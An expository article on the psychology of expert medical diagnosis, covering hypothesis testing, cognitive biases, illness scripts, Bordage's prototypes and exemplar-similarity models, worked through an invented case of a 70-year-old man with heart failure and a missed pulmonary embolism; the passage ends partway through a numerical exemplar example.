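# Illness scripts and remembered cases in expert medical diagnosis

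## How doctors reach a diagnosis

Diagnosis is deciding which disease explains a patient's complaints. Psychologists and medical educators have studied how doctors do this since the early 1970s, mostly by watching them work on real, acted or written cases. This research has led to the view that experienced doctors diagnose largely by matching the patient in front of them to something in memory. Researchers have proposed two main kinds of memory that doctors could be using, illness scripts and exemplars. An illness script is a doctor's organised knowledge of one disease: who gets it, what goes wrong in the body, and how it shows itself. An exemplar is the memory of one particular earlier patient.

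Until about 1980, most researchers attributed expertise in diagnosis to skill in problem solving rather than to memory. They thought a good doctor could apply the same method to any case. Some medical schools planned their teaching around this view, reasoning that students should learn the method because facts would soon be out of date.

### A breathless man of 70

An invented patient illustrates that method. He is 70 and has heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs and legs. He arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with a fast pulse, low blood oxygen and swollen legs. All of this fits worsening heart failure, but the real cause is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that formed in a leg vein, broke loose and lodged in a lung artery. He had an operation three weeks ago, and his left calf is more swollen than his right, but nobody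 has yet asked about operations or compared his calves.

Patients much like him are common. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, analysed 108,019 visits to American veterans' emergency departments by people with heart failure who were short of breath. Their average age was 71.9, and nearly all were men. Doctors diagnosed a pulmonary embolism within 30 days of 1.1 percent of the visits. A doctor who ranks heart failure above pulmonary embolism will therefore be wrong about this patient but right about nearly all others like him.

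Within a few minutes of meeting him, the doctor has a short list of possible diagnoses: worsening heart failure, pneumonia, a heart attack, perhaps a clot. Each diagnosis implies further findings. If heart failure is the cause, he has probably gained weight and sleeps badly lying flat, and his blood should contain a lot of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases. Pneumonia should come with fever and a cough. A clot is more likely if he has had recent surgery, cancer or an earlier clot, is coughing up blood, or has a single swollen leg. The doctor can look for one with a blood test for clot fragments (the D-dimer), a CT scan of the chest or an ultrasound of the legs. The doctor checks for these findings by asking questions, examining him and ordering tests, and keeps or drops each diagnosis as the results come in.

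Researchers call this the hypothetico-deductive method. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, describe it as a guided search for the findings that each hypothesis predicts. The method is efficient, which matters because doctors can't ask every question or order every test. Its weakness is that a doctor who never thinks of a clot, for example, has no reason to compare the patient's calves.

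### The same method in good and average hands

Two research groups, at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada, set out to observe how doctors reach a diagnosis. According to Norman's *Research in clinical reasoning* (2005), both watched experienced clinicians and students with standardised patients, people trained to present the same case each time. The Michigan group encouraged its subjects to think aloud. The McMaster group filmed the encounter, then played the tape back to the doctor, who explained what they had been thinking.

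Thinking aloud might change how people think. Sarah Sprafka examined this in her doctoral thesis at Michigan State, *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization* (1973), and found that verbalising made little overall difference to performance. How early people formed their first hypothesis and how many they formed also made little difference.

Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sprafka published the Michigan work as *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), now a classic of the field. They had hoped to learn what separates outstanding physicians from average ones, but their main result was that they found no difference on most of their measures. According to *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1996), excellent and average physicians did not differ in how much information they sought, when they formed a first hypothesis,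 how many hypotheses they considered, or how many of the critical findings they uncovered. Even students who had not started their clinical training formed hypotheses early.

The differences that did appear were in content. The better diagnosticians had better early hypotheses. They also judged more accurately what a finding meant for the hypotheses they were considering, which Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues (1984), in *LCS*, single out as a sign that the difference came from knowledge. Thoroughness can't replace this judgment, because a doctor can collect every fact about the breathless man, including his swollen calf, and still wrongly attribute the swelling to his heart.

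A finding of no difference between levels of expertise is only as reliable as the measures used, and these were mostly counts. Norman criticized the hypothetico-deductive model as too general, because people at every level were doing roughly the same thing. The model therefore cannot distinguish experts from everyone else.

In *Clinical problem-solving by medical students*, Neufeld, Norman and colleagues in the McMaster group (1981) compared random samples of students from three classes with practising doctors. They also observed 22 students once a year from before their hospital training until their first year after graduation. The students' diagnoses and treatment plans improved with education, but most measures of their reasoning process were unrelated to it. The only process measure that rose with both education and results was a score for the content of the students' hypotheses.

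### When the right answer is not on the first list

Most of the early studies dealt with specialists, who might not reason as ordinary doctors do. Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982), in *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, therefore picked 18 family physicians and 19 general internists at random and studied 62 of their encounters with simulated patients, covering four different problems. The doctors consistently formed several hypotheses early and chose questions to decide among them, rather than working through a standard set of questions before reasoning about the answers.

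The best-known finding from this study, as Custers and colleagues report it, is that doctors who had the correct diagnosis among their first hypotheses almost always recognised it in the end. When it was absent, they missed it in about six cases out of seven. If the same held for the breathless man, a correct diagnosis would depend largely on whether the doctor thought of a clot in the opening minutes.

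The figure comes from at most a few dozen encounters, and it does not show that a poor first list causes the later miss. A doctor who knows little about pulmonary embolism will neither think of it early nor recognise it late, so ignorance could explain both failures. Barrows and colleagues also concluded that forming hypotheses promptly contributed to accuracy, which seems to conflict slightly with Norman's summary that experts form hypotheses no faster than novices. The two statements may be compatible, since Barrows and colleagues compared practising doctors with one another and included no novices.

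### Skill that does not travel

Researchers also found that success on one case barely predicted success on the next. This was even stronger evidence against a general method, because a diagnostician who succeeds through a way of reasoning should do well on case after case. Norman puts the typical correlation between success on one problem and success on another at 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that performance on one case accounted for 1 to 9 percent of the variation in performance on the next. Elstein named this weak relation between cases "content specificity".

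Doctors' diagnostic performance varies from case to case, and not only because they specialise. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, note that later studies found the same variation among cases from a single specialty. A doctor who finds a clot in one breathless patient's lung may well miss a different lung disease in the next patient. Eva (2004), in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, concludes that reasoning ability is not a trait that a person carries from case to case, but grants that some people are undoubtedly better diagnosticians than others.

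### From method to knowledge

These results showed that good and poor diagnosticians both tested hypotheses, so this general method could not explain the difference between them. Knowledge was a more promising explanation, because a doctor's knowledge, like their performance, varies from one disease to another. A doctor may know one disease from long experience and another only from a lecture.

Research on chess had changed in the same way. Feltovich and colleagues point out that strong and weak players did not differ in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they searched, and that psychologists had begun to study what strong players know instead. The corresponding question in medicine was how a doctor comes to think of a particular hypothesis, which researchers could not answer by counting hypotheses or timing the first one.

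Some critics doubted that the early hypotheses were hypotheses at all. In a 1985 critique, Christine McGuire focused on the remark that diagnoses "pop" into the clinician's head within moments, which sounded to McGuire more like matching a pattern than forming a hypothesis. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes the critique at length. Elstein came to a similar view. In their 2002 review, Elstein and Schwarz judge it likely that experienced physicians test hypotheses systematically only in difficult cases, and otherwise recognise a pattern or recall the answer directly. Whether a case is difficult depends on what the doctor already knows.

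Norman describes a difficulty that arose when research turned to experts' knowledge. Experts probably know more than novices about everything in their field, including mechanisms, symptoms, probabilities and individual patients. Showing that they have more of one kind of knowledge therefore does not show that they use it to diagnose.

### Weighing and recognising

Testing hypotheses is now usually called analytic reasoning, in which doctors deliberately weigh the findings. The standard term for recognising a pattern is non-analytic reasoning, which is rapid and often happens without doctors being aware of what prompted it.

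Eva shows the difference between analysing a case and remembering one by presenting the same patient twice. The article opens with a 43-year-old woman who woke up breathless, with chest pain, fever and a sore throat, and who had been coughing up blood. An analytic reader considers the findings one at a time, taking the sore throat as evidence for pneumonia and the blood as evidence for a clot in the lung. Two pages later Eva repeats the case word for word and asks again for a diagnosis. This time the reader remembers the patient and gives the diagnosis without weighing the findings.

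The strictest form of analytic reasoning is calculation with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under the theorem, the odds of a disease after a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. If the breathless man's probability of a clot starts at 1.1 percent, the odds are about 0.011. If, for illustration, his lopsided calves are ten times as common in patients with a clot as in those without one, the odds rise to 0.11, a probability of about 10 percent. A clot is still far from certain, but there is ample reason to order a scan. Elstein and Schwarz think that only a minority of clinicians reason this way in daily practice. A doctor reasoning non-analytically would see the man and immediately think of heart failure or, with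 luck and the right experience, a clot.

Few researchers now believe that doctors use only recognition or only analysis. In Eva's model, doctors rely mostly on recognition at the start of a consultation and mostly on analysis when they test their hypotheses, with each influencing the other throughout. Theorists disagree about whether analysis always takes place. According to *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* (Raharjanti, Wiguna and colleagues, 2021), Croskerry holds that analysis starts when recognition fails, while Pelaccia holds that it always follows recognition, to check the result. Raharjanti and colleagues add that many mental processes do not fit neatly into either category.

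### Errors that begin with the first impression

Quick recognition is usually right when the patient is typical. Researchers use four main terms for the ways a doctor can fail to correct a wrong first diagnosis.

Anchoring bias means staying with an early diagnosis despite later findings that speak against it. For example, a doctor who has decided on heart failure may notice a swollen left calf and explain it away. Psychologists introduced the term to describe how people making estimates start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. Elstein and Schwarz report this tendency and a seemingly opposite one, in which clinicians give more weight to information they receive late in a case than to information they receive early. These can both be true if clinicians give the latest finding the most weight but still revise their judgment too little overall.

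Availability bias means judging a diagnosis more likely than it is because it comes to mind easily. A doctor who has treated several patients with worsening heart failure that week may diagnose the breathless man with it too. If the doctor had seen a memorable case of a clot the day before, the same bias would have helped.

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how someone presents the same case. The nurse at the entrance might write "short of breath" on the man's record, or "short of breath, heart failure". The longer note may lead the doctor to consider his heart first. Framing can therefore influence a doctor before they meet the patient. In *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, a think-aloud study of residents (qualified doctors in specialist training), some appeared to fix on one diagnosis after reading the patient's notes, and gave it up only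 after strong contrary evidence such as an x-ray.

*The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* defines premature closure as deciding on a diagnosis before gathering enough information to rule out other causes. The breathless man's doctor makes this error by finding a raised BNP and prescribing a drug to drain the fluid without asking about past operations.

These labels overlap. A doctor who reads the nurse's note, settles on heart failure and stops looking could fit three of them at once. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, add a fifth label, confirmation bias, in which the doctor looks mainly for evidence that supports the favoured diagnosis. They cite a study in which even specialists in diagnostic error frequently disagreed about which biases a given case contained. How often such biases, rather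 than gaps in knowledge, cause real errors is disputed.

### Two proposals about what is stored

The doctor's diagnosis of the breathless man depends a great deal on which diseases come to mind first, and that must depend on what the doctor has in memory. One proposal is that doctors store general knowledge of each disease as an illness script. A clot would then come to mind because the man's operation three weeks ago and sudden breathlessness fit the doctor's general picture of pulmonary embolism. The other proposal is that doctors also remember particular patients, and a new patient reminds the doctor of the ones he resembles. The doctor would then think of a clot because this man is like a woman who came in last winter after a hip replacement. Elstein and Schwarz found research support for both matching to a general picture and matching to particular cases, and Schmidt and Mamede think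 a doctor's memory probably holds several forms of knowledge at once.

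## What an illness script contains and how it forms

The illness script comes from an older idea in psychology, the schema. In experiments published in 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked English readers to retell a Native American folk tale. They changed it to resemble stories they already knew, for instance by turning canoes into boats. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild an event from organised knowledge of how such things usually go, rather than storing an exact copy of it. He called this knowledge a schema.

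Roger Schank, a computer scientist, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist, made a more specific proposal in 1977. Someone who hears that John went to a restaurant and paid the bill will assume that he ate, although nobody said so. Schank and Abelson explained this by supposing that the listener has a script for restaurants, a stored sequence of the events to expect there. Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1998) explain in *The Role of Illness Scripts in the Development of Medical Diagnostic Expertise* that some parts of such a script are fixed, such as the waiter and the bill. Others are slots whose values can vary, such as the waiter's age or whether there is soup. If the story doesn't fill a slot, the listener assumes its usual value, called the default value.

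According to Custers's *Thirty years of illness scripts* (2015), scripts entered medicine through attempts to build computer programs that could diagnose. Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows proposed the illness script in 1984 and gave it three parts. Enabling conditions are facts about the patient's background that make the disease more or less likely, such as age, medication or recent travel. The fault is the malfunction in the body, such as an organism invading tissue. The consequences are the complaints, signs and test results that the fault produces.

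An illness script is a sequence that runs from circumstances through malfunction to results. Unlike a restaurant script, it has no slots for actors or their plans. The patient's wish for relief and the doctor's wish for the right answer are not part of how a clot travels to the lung.

Researchers have disagreed about whether doctors store this sequence or assemble it. In 1996 Custers and colleagues wrote that Feltovich and Barrows thought doctors construct a script for each patient. Custers's group preferred a ready-made script that describes the disease in general, as in Schank and Abelson's theory. If doctors build each script afresh, a missed clot suggests that the doctor applied general knowledge badly to this patient. If scripts are ready-made, the doctor either had a poor script for pulmonary embolism or had a good one that didn't come to mind. Most later work uses the ready-made version.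 By 1998 the same three researchers were attributing general knowledge structures to Feltovich and Barrows as well.

### Two scripts for one breathless man

In the ready-made version, a doctor has a script for every disease they know, although the script for a disease they have rarely met may be almost empty. The table below sketches what an experienced doctor's scripts might contain for the two diseases relevant to the breathless man of 70. The default is what the doctor assumes unless there is evidence otherwise. The permitted range is how far a patient can depart from the default and still plausibly have the disease.

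| Slot | Worsening heart failure: default | Worsening heart failure: permitted range | Pulmonary embolism: default | Pulmonary embolism: permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling condition: age | Over 65 | Any adult | Over 50 | Any adult, rarely a child |
| Enabling condition: medical history | Known heart failure or an earlier heart attack | No known heart disease | Recent surgery, cancer or an earlier clot | Heart failure, long bed rest, or no risk factor at all |
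| Enabling condition: medication and habits | Missed water tablets, salty food | No obvious trigger | Oestrogen tablets, a long journey | Neither |
| Fault | A weak heart lets fluid back up into the lungs and legs | A heart that pumps strongly but fills poorly | A clot from a leg vein blocks a lung artery | A clot from a vein elsewhere |
| Consequence: onset of breathlessness | Over days, worse when lying flat | Minutes to weeks | Sudden | Seconds to weeks |
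| Consequence: chest pain | None | Tightness | Sharp, on breathing in | None |
| Consequence: legs | Both swollen alike | No swelling, or one leg somewhat worse | One calf swollen and sore | No swelling, or both legs swollen |
| Consequence: sound of the lungs | Crackles | Clear, or wheezing | Clear | Crackles |
| Consequence: BNP in the blood | High | Lower in very overweight patients | Normal | High if the clot strains the heart |
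| Consequence: D-dimer in the blood | Slightly raised | Normal to high | High | Very rarely normal |

The ranges must be wide because patients with the same disease vary widely, so almost everything typical of heart failure also falls within the ranges for pulmonary embolism. Even the man's known heart failure belongs in both scripts, since people with weak hearts are more prone to clots. The two diseases differ mainly in their defaults, so a doctor who checks only whether the findings are compatible with heart failure will nearly always find that they are.

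### From the first glance to the diagnosis

The doctor sees an elderly man struggling for breath and reads "heart failure" in his record. These early cues bring the heart-failure script to mind, usually without the doctor noticing. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, call this step script activation. In the first minute a doctor knows little beyond the patient's background and main complaint, so activation depends heavily on enabling conditions. Custers and colleagues assume that a script comes to mind as a whole or not at all. A doctor who thinks of heart failure therefore expects crackling lungs and a high BNP before examining the patient.

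How much this head start helps depends on the quality of the cues. The man's operation is not in his record, and he has not thought to mention it. A doctor who has never met him can use only the background that is visible or written down, and all of it suggests a heart problem.

Next the doctor fills the script's slots with the man's own details, which is called instantiation. He is 70, his legs are swollen, and his breathlessness began this morning. Details that match the defaults take almost no effort to fill in, but an unusual one takes longer because the doctor has to judge whether it still fits. The sudden breathlessness is unusual in this way, because heart failure can worsen within a morning but usually doesn't.

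Where the doctor has no information, the default stays in place. Lubarsky and colleagues describe a doctor who matches several features of migraine and then assumes, without asking, that sleep relieves this patient's headaches. Similarly, the default for the breathless man is that both legs swell alike, so his doctor may glance at two swollen ankles and believe that the calves match too. An hour later, the doctor may be unable to tell what they saw from what they assumed, much as Bartlett's readers sincerely remembered boats.

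An active script also gives the doctor expectations about findings that nobody has looked for yet, and these guide the next questions and tests. Lubarsky and colleagues compare the doctor to a diner who walks into a restaurant and sees an elephant in the corner. Because she knows what restaurants are like, she can ignore the tables and attend to the elephant. Doctors can similarly save their attention for surprises, but they can only be surprised by findings they collect, and the heart-failure script, for example, doesn't prompt them to ask about surgery.

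Some of the findings doctors collect will fit more than one disease. The man's BNP comes back high, as the doctor expected, but a large clot can also raise it by straining the heart. The doctor needs both scripts to judge how much better the result fits one disease than the other.

Scripts for everyday events rarely compete like this. If something odd happens in a restaurant, the customer still knows it is a restaurant. Custers and colleagues point out that an odd finding in a patient, by contrast, lowers the probability that the doctor has the right script. It may also activate another one. In Lubarsky and colleagues' example, the doctor discovers that the patient with the supposed migraine has a fever, and immediately thinks of a brain abscess. The doctor then weighs each new finding against both scripts.

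A finding can also lie so far outside the permitted range that the doctor drops the script. A low BNP would almost be enough to make a doctor drop the script for heart failure. Custers and colleagues expected doctors to decide quickly when a patient is typical of the disease or has findings that are impossible in it, and most slowly when the findings are unusual but possible.

The man's swollen left calf is unusual but possible in heart failure, so it should make the doctor slightly less sure of that diagnosis. It may also activate the script for pulmonary embolism, in which one swollen calf is the default finding. If it does, the doctor will ask about recent operations and learn that he had one. If it does not, the doctor has a slightly worse match but no alternative, and will probably keep the diagnosis. This is how script theory would explain anchoring. Describing scripts as competing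 can mislead, because it suggests that only one can be correct. This man has both heart failure and a clot, so a doctor who correctly diagnoses heart failure still has to find the clot.

Availability bias is harder to explain with this account. Lubarsky and colleagues write that when the next patient enters, a doctor dismisses the active scripts from working memory, the part of memory that holds what a person is currently thinking about. If nothing else carried over, the heart-failure patients seen on Monday could not influence a diagnosis on Tuesday. The theory needs the further assumption that a script becomes easier to activate once the doctor has used it. Lubarsky and colleagues allow that each patient updates the doctor's scripts, but they do not say that the effect should be strongest for the most recent patients.

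### From biology to remembered patients

A new medical student has no illness scripts, or only the crude ones a layperson has. *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise* (Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen, 1990) proposed a theory of how scripts develop, and *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) set it out in more detail. Schmidt and Boshuizen hold that experts diagnose ordinary cases with a different kind of knowledge from knowledge of causes. Other researchers had assumed that students become experts by learning more about causes and organising that knowledge better.

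Students begin by building causal networks, chains of biological causes and effects. Asked about the breathless man, a student in the early years might reason that the left side of the man's heart is weak, so blood backs up in the lungs, the pressure forces fluid into the air sacs, less oxygen reaches the blood, and he breathes faster to make up for it. The student would then start a new chain to explain what is happening in his legs. Students do this slow work because they cannot yet see that the findings form a pattern.

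As students use these chains repeatedly, they condense them into a few summary concepts, a process called encapsulation. A more advanced student says "fluid overload" without listing each step. In Schmidt and Mamede's example of a patient with an infected heart valve, students worked forward from a contaminated syringe, through each stage of the infection, to the patient's symptoms. Experts covered most of that chain with the word "sepsis", the body's dangerous reaction to an infection.

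Experts might also leave out the biology because they have forgotten it or no longer connect it with diagnosis. Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992), in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, found that experts had deeper biomedical knowledge than students, which counts against forgetting. Norman offers the simpler explanation that experts seldom need it, just as someone who has memorised 14 times 14 does not have to multiply. In a rival theory, which Monajemi (2014) calls the two-worlds view in *The Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, biological and clinical knowledge remain separate, and doctors turn to biology mainly to explain a case. On the encapsulation view, the biology is inside the clinical concepts, so a doctor who says "sepsis" is using it without spelling it out.

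Students form illness scripts as they meet patients. The packed concepts become the script's description of the fault. Students attach the typical findings to it as consequences, and gradually add the circumstances in which people get the disease. The finished script contains much about what patients with the disease are like, but little explicit biology.

Memories of particular patients, or exemplars, are the last kind of knowledge to develop. According to Schmidt and Boshuizen, they form when doctors use scripts. A doctor who fills in a script for one patient keeps the filled-in version and can use it when a similar patient arrives. Custers and colleagues raised the opposite possibility, that trainees rely on memories of a few recent patients while experienced doctors rely on general scripts without irrelevant details. They had no direct evidence for this and thought their own results did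 not favour it. Still, the order of the last two stages was unsettled, even among people who had helped to develop the theory.

Schmidt and Boshuizen compare the stages to layers of sediment. The older layers remain, and a doctor goes back to them when the newer ones fail. Custers and colleagues use the term "unfolding" for going from a packed concept back to its biological details. The breathless man's doctor could do this with "fluid overload". Fluid backing up from a weak heart raises the pressure in the veins of both legs, which does not readily explain why the left calf is larger. A local cause, such as a blocked vein, would explain it. A second-year student who explains every finding might notice this problem before an expert who has already recognised the case.

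The theory is vague about how a doctor knows when to unfold. Experts are supposed to go back to biology when no script represents the case adequately, but the heart-failure script represents this man quite well even though heart failure is the wrong diagnosis.

Norman, who co-wrote the original 1990 paper, later remarked that the stages reflect the order in which medical schools teach. Students learn mechanisms first, then rules of diagnosis, and then see patients. The stages could therefore be a result of the curriculum. Following students who saw patients from their first week would help to settle this, because they might form scripts before they had learned much biology to include in them. Norman adds that the paper left open how much each kind of knowledge contributes to an expert's performance.

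### Why background knowledge comes last

Students learn early that pulmonary embolism causes sudden breathlessness. According to the theory, they take much longer to make full use of the factors that make a patient more likely to have it. Custers and colleagues think that doctors continue to integrate these factors, called enabling conditions, into their scripts well after graduation, and that this requires long experience with real patients.

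One reason is that the fault causes the consequences, so a student who understands the fault can work out many of them. Enabling conditions often have only a statistical connection with the fault. Schmidt and Boshuizen give the example of heart attacks, which are more common in men over 40, although being a man over 40 does not itself block the artery. Custers and colleagues note that alcoholism makes inflammation of the pancreas more likely in general but may have nothing to do with it in a particular drinker. A student cannot derive such connections from biology. A textbook can list them, but a list gives little sense of how strongly each one should affect a diagnosis.

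Students may also undervalue this information. Schmidt and Boshuizen informally observed that students seem to think a proper diagnosis should rest on "solid" evidence such as signs and symptoms. Such a student might consider it almost cheating to suspect a clot because the patient had an operation.

The theory is compatible with students knowing about enabling conditions. Custers and colleagues found that advanced students could name many of them when asked to describe a typical patient, and concluded that students have the knowledge but do not use it unprompted. For example, a student who can name surgery as a risk factor for pulmonary embolism may not ask a breathless man whether he has had any.

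The lack of a causal link may explain the late integration of some enabling conditions better than others. Students learn early that surgery promotes clots because blood flows slowly in the legs of someone lying in bed and clots more readily after an injury. If the lack of a causal link delays integration, we would expect students to learn to use surgery as a clue to pulmonary embolism before they learn to use age and sex as clues to a heart attack. If they learn to use all enabling conditions equally late, something else must explain the delay, perhaps the number of patients they have seen.

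### More than a name for organised knowledge?

Few people, if any, would deny that experts' knowledge is organised, so the term "script" is informative only if it excludes some kinds of organisation. Lubarsky and colleagues, who favour the theory, concede that scripts, prototypes and exemplars have more similarities than differences. Schmidt and Mamede observe that all such proposals link a disease in memory to a set of observable findings, some of which bring the disease to mind. Norman lists further candidates, including decision trees that start from a complaint and tables of the probability of each symptom in each disease. He answers "yes and no" to the question of whether all of these can be right, since experts probably do accumulate knowledge of every kind.

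The theory makes three predictions, and a clear failure of any of them would damage it. If scripts have a fixed order, experts should recall a case in that order even after hearing it out of order. If a script comes to mind as a whole, doctors should take in typical symptoms faster when the patient's background is also typical. If background knowledge joins the script last, information about a patient's age, history and habits should help experienced doctors much more than beginners. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with interviews, recall tests and reading times.

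Finding that experienced doctors do gain more from knowing a patient's background would be less informative than finding that they don't, because script theory isn't the only possible explanation. Script theory attributes the gain to the enabling conditions in their scripts. But a doctor who remembered only individual patients, and had no general scripts, would also remember how old those patients were and what had happened to them, and so would benefit from the background too.

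Schmidt and Boshuizen, who helped develop the theory, have made it harder to refute by broadening the term "script" to cover every level of generality, from a whole category of disease down to one remembered patient. On that definition, evidence that a doctor was thinking of a particular patient no longer counts against scripts. Researchers also differ on what a script contains. Schmidt and Mamede include the options for managing the disease, whereas Custers and colleagues put statements about treatment in a miscellaneous category outside the script's three parts. Stephenson, Cook and colleagues, in *Management reasoning scripts*, examine whether doctors have separate scripts for managing patients. In 1992 Boshuizen and Schmidt described three stages of development ending with encapsulation, but a year later they described three ending with memories of patients.

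Custers took a more favourable view in 2015, judging that the illness script concept has solid underpinnings. That judgement fits the narrow version of the concept better than the broad one. The narrow version describes a script as a ready-made package with default values, ranges and an order, which is a testable claim about memory. The broad version allows a script to be general or particular, with or without treatment, so it is closer to a label for whatever the doctor knows.

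### Bordage's prototypes and contrasts

Georges Bordage developed a different account of what good diagnosticians know, starting with his doctoral dissertation at Michigan State, *The Cognitive Structure of Medical Knowledge*. His account draws on prototype theory, in which people organise a category around its clearest example and judge other members by how much they resemble it. A prototype of heart failure would look much like the default column of a script, but it would not specify the permitted ranges or need to run in order from background to fault to consequences.

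Bordage's more distinctive idea is that good diagnosticians translate a patient's story into abstract terms, which Bordage calls semantic qualifiers. These usually come in opposing pairs, such as acute or chronic, and large joint or small joint. In *La prise de décision en médecine* (2005), Bordage traces the approach to structural semantics, which studies how words get their meaning from their contrasts with other words. When the breathless man says that he was fine yesterday and that his left sock feels tight, the doctor translates this into "acute" breathlessness with "asymmetric" swelling. The translation helps because the same contrasts distinguish diseases. Every student learns, for example, that clots cause swelling on one side.

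Norman summarises Bordage's four levels of skill, which differ in how people discuss a case. In reduced discourse the speaker mentions a few findings, such as breathlessness and swollen legs, without connecting them. In dispersed discourse the speaker lists many findings in no useful order, giving the sock, the water tablets and the pulse equal weight. At the elaborated level the speaker uses many contrasts and ties them to diagnoses, noting for example that the onset was acute rather than gradual and the swelling asymmetric rather than even, which favours a clot over heart failure alone. At the compiled level the speaker quickly gives a correct summary, such as "acute breathlessness and a swollen calf after surgery, probably an embolism".

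These levels are related to diagnostic accuracy, but that does not show that using the contrasts makes people accurate, because a doctor who has already recognised the clot knows which findings matter and can easily summarise them clearly.

Bordage's account is compatible with scripts, since a doctor could translate the findings first and then match the translation to a script. But the two accounts explain the same mistake differently. Suppose the doctor has seen both of the man's calves and still diagnoses only heart failure. A follower of Bordage would suspect that the doctor thought of them as "swollen legs" and never described the swelling as asymmetric. A script theorist would first suspect that the doctor didn't know about the man's operation, without which the script for pulmonary embolism was unlikely to come to mind. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by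 telling some doctors about the surgery and others that the swelling is asymmetric, then counting how many in each group think of a clot.

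## Diagnosis by similarity to remembered patients

Scripts and prototypes are both general descriptions of a disease. According to exemplar theory, a doctor can diagnose without such a description by comparing the patient with remembered patients. For example, the doctor can give a breathless 70-year-old man the diagnosis that the most similar remembered patients turned out to have.

The theory comes from experiments on how people learn to sort things into categories. In the 1970s, most explanations of this skill included the idea that people compare a new animal with a general idea of the category, such as an average dog. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people judge entirely from the individual dogs they remember. People may also know general facts about dogs, but in this theory those facts play no part in the judgement.

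Lee Brooks, a psychologist at McMaster who later studied diagnosis with Norman, had reached a similar view independently. In one of his experiments, which Medin and Schaffer describe, people learned to name complicated symbols, each standing for an animal or a city. Brooks told them only afterwards that the names divided into Old World and New World, and asked them to sort new symbols the same way. They had no reason to look for a rule while learning the names, and seemed to sort each new symbol by which old one it resembled. When the material was hard to analyse, this incidental learning worked better than setting out to learn the categories. Brooks called such judgements non-analytic and, according to Hannah's *Feature Representations and Analytic/Nonanalytic Processing* (2005), thought they rest on overall similarity to earlier items.

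### Similarity in numbers

Robert Nosofsky, a psychologist at Indiana University, gave Medin and Schaffer's theory a more general mathematical form in 1986. The calculation starts with the distance between the new patient, x, and one stored patient, y:

d = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

The index i numbers the findings, xᵢ and yᵢ are the two patients' values on finding i, and Σ is the sum over all findings. A yes-or-no finding has the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, so |xᵢ − yᵢ| is 0 when the patients agree and 1 when they differ. The attention weight wᵢ is the share of the doctor's attention given to finding i, so the weights add up to 1. The distance ranges from 0 for identical patients to 1 for patients who differ on every finding.

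The next formula turns distance into similarity:

s = exp(−c · d)

The expression exp(…) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and similarity shrinks towards 0 as patients differ more. The sensitivity, c, determines how fast it shrinks. Only near-identical patients seem similar to a doctor with a high c, while most patients seem somewhat alike to a doctor with a low c.

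Finally, the doctor chooses between diseases A and B according to their shares of the total similarity:

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

S_A is the sum of the new patient's similarities to every stored patient with disease A, and S_B is the same sum for disease B. P(A) is the probability that the doctor will diagnose A, not the probability that the patient has it. If P(A) is 0.30, about 30 of every 100 doctors with the same memories and the same weights would diagnose A. Medin and Schaffer also considered a simpler process with much the same result, in which the doctor retrieves a single earlier patient and copies that patient's diagnosis. The more similar an earlier patient is to the new one, the more likely the doctor is to retrieve that patient.

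Because similarity is exponential, each mismatch multiplies it by a number below 1. With c = 4 and three equally weighted findings, one mismatch leaves a similarity of 0.26, two leave 0.07 and three leave 0.02. Medin and Schaffer had used multiplication from the start, and they gave the example of a mannequin, which resembles a human being in many ways but is lifeless, and that one difference is enough to outweigh all the similarities. If people added up the points of resemblance instead, it would be harder to explain why nobody mistakes a mannequin for a person.

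Multiplication also makes one very similar patient and one dissimilar patient count for more together than two moderately similar ones. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by m, a number between 0 and 1, then a patient with one mismatch and a patient with three contribute a total of m + m³, while two patients who both have two mismatches contribute a total of 2m². The first total is always larger, by m(1 − m)². With m = 0.26, the totals are 0.28 and 0.14, although both pairs average two mismatches per patient.

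### Five earlier patients

Suppose the breathless man mentions a sharp pain when he breathes in. His record lists heart failure, and the doctor has not compared his calves but assumes they match. He is therefore coded as (1, 1, 0) on three findings: known heart failure, pain on breathing, and one-sided calf swelling. The doctor remembers three patients with worsening heart failure and two with a pulmonary embolism. The patients and the sensitivity of 4 are invented.

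| Remembered patients | Findings | Differs from the man in | Similarity, equal weights | Similarity, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with heart failure | (1, 0, 0) | Pain | 0.264 each | 0.449 each |
| One with an embolism | (0, 1, 1) | Heart failure, calf | 0.069 | 0.041 |
| One with an embolism | (0, 1, 0) | Heart failure | 0.264 | 0.091 |

With equal weights of one third, each heart failure patient is at distance 1/3 and contributes exp(−4/3) = 0.264, so the three together contribute 0.791. The embolism patients contribute 0.069 + 0.264 = 0.333. The share for embolism is 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.791), or about 0.30.

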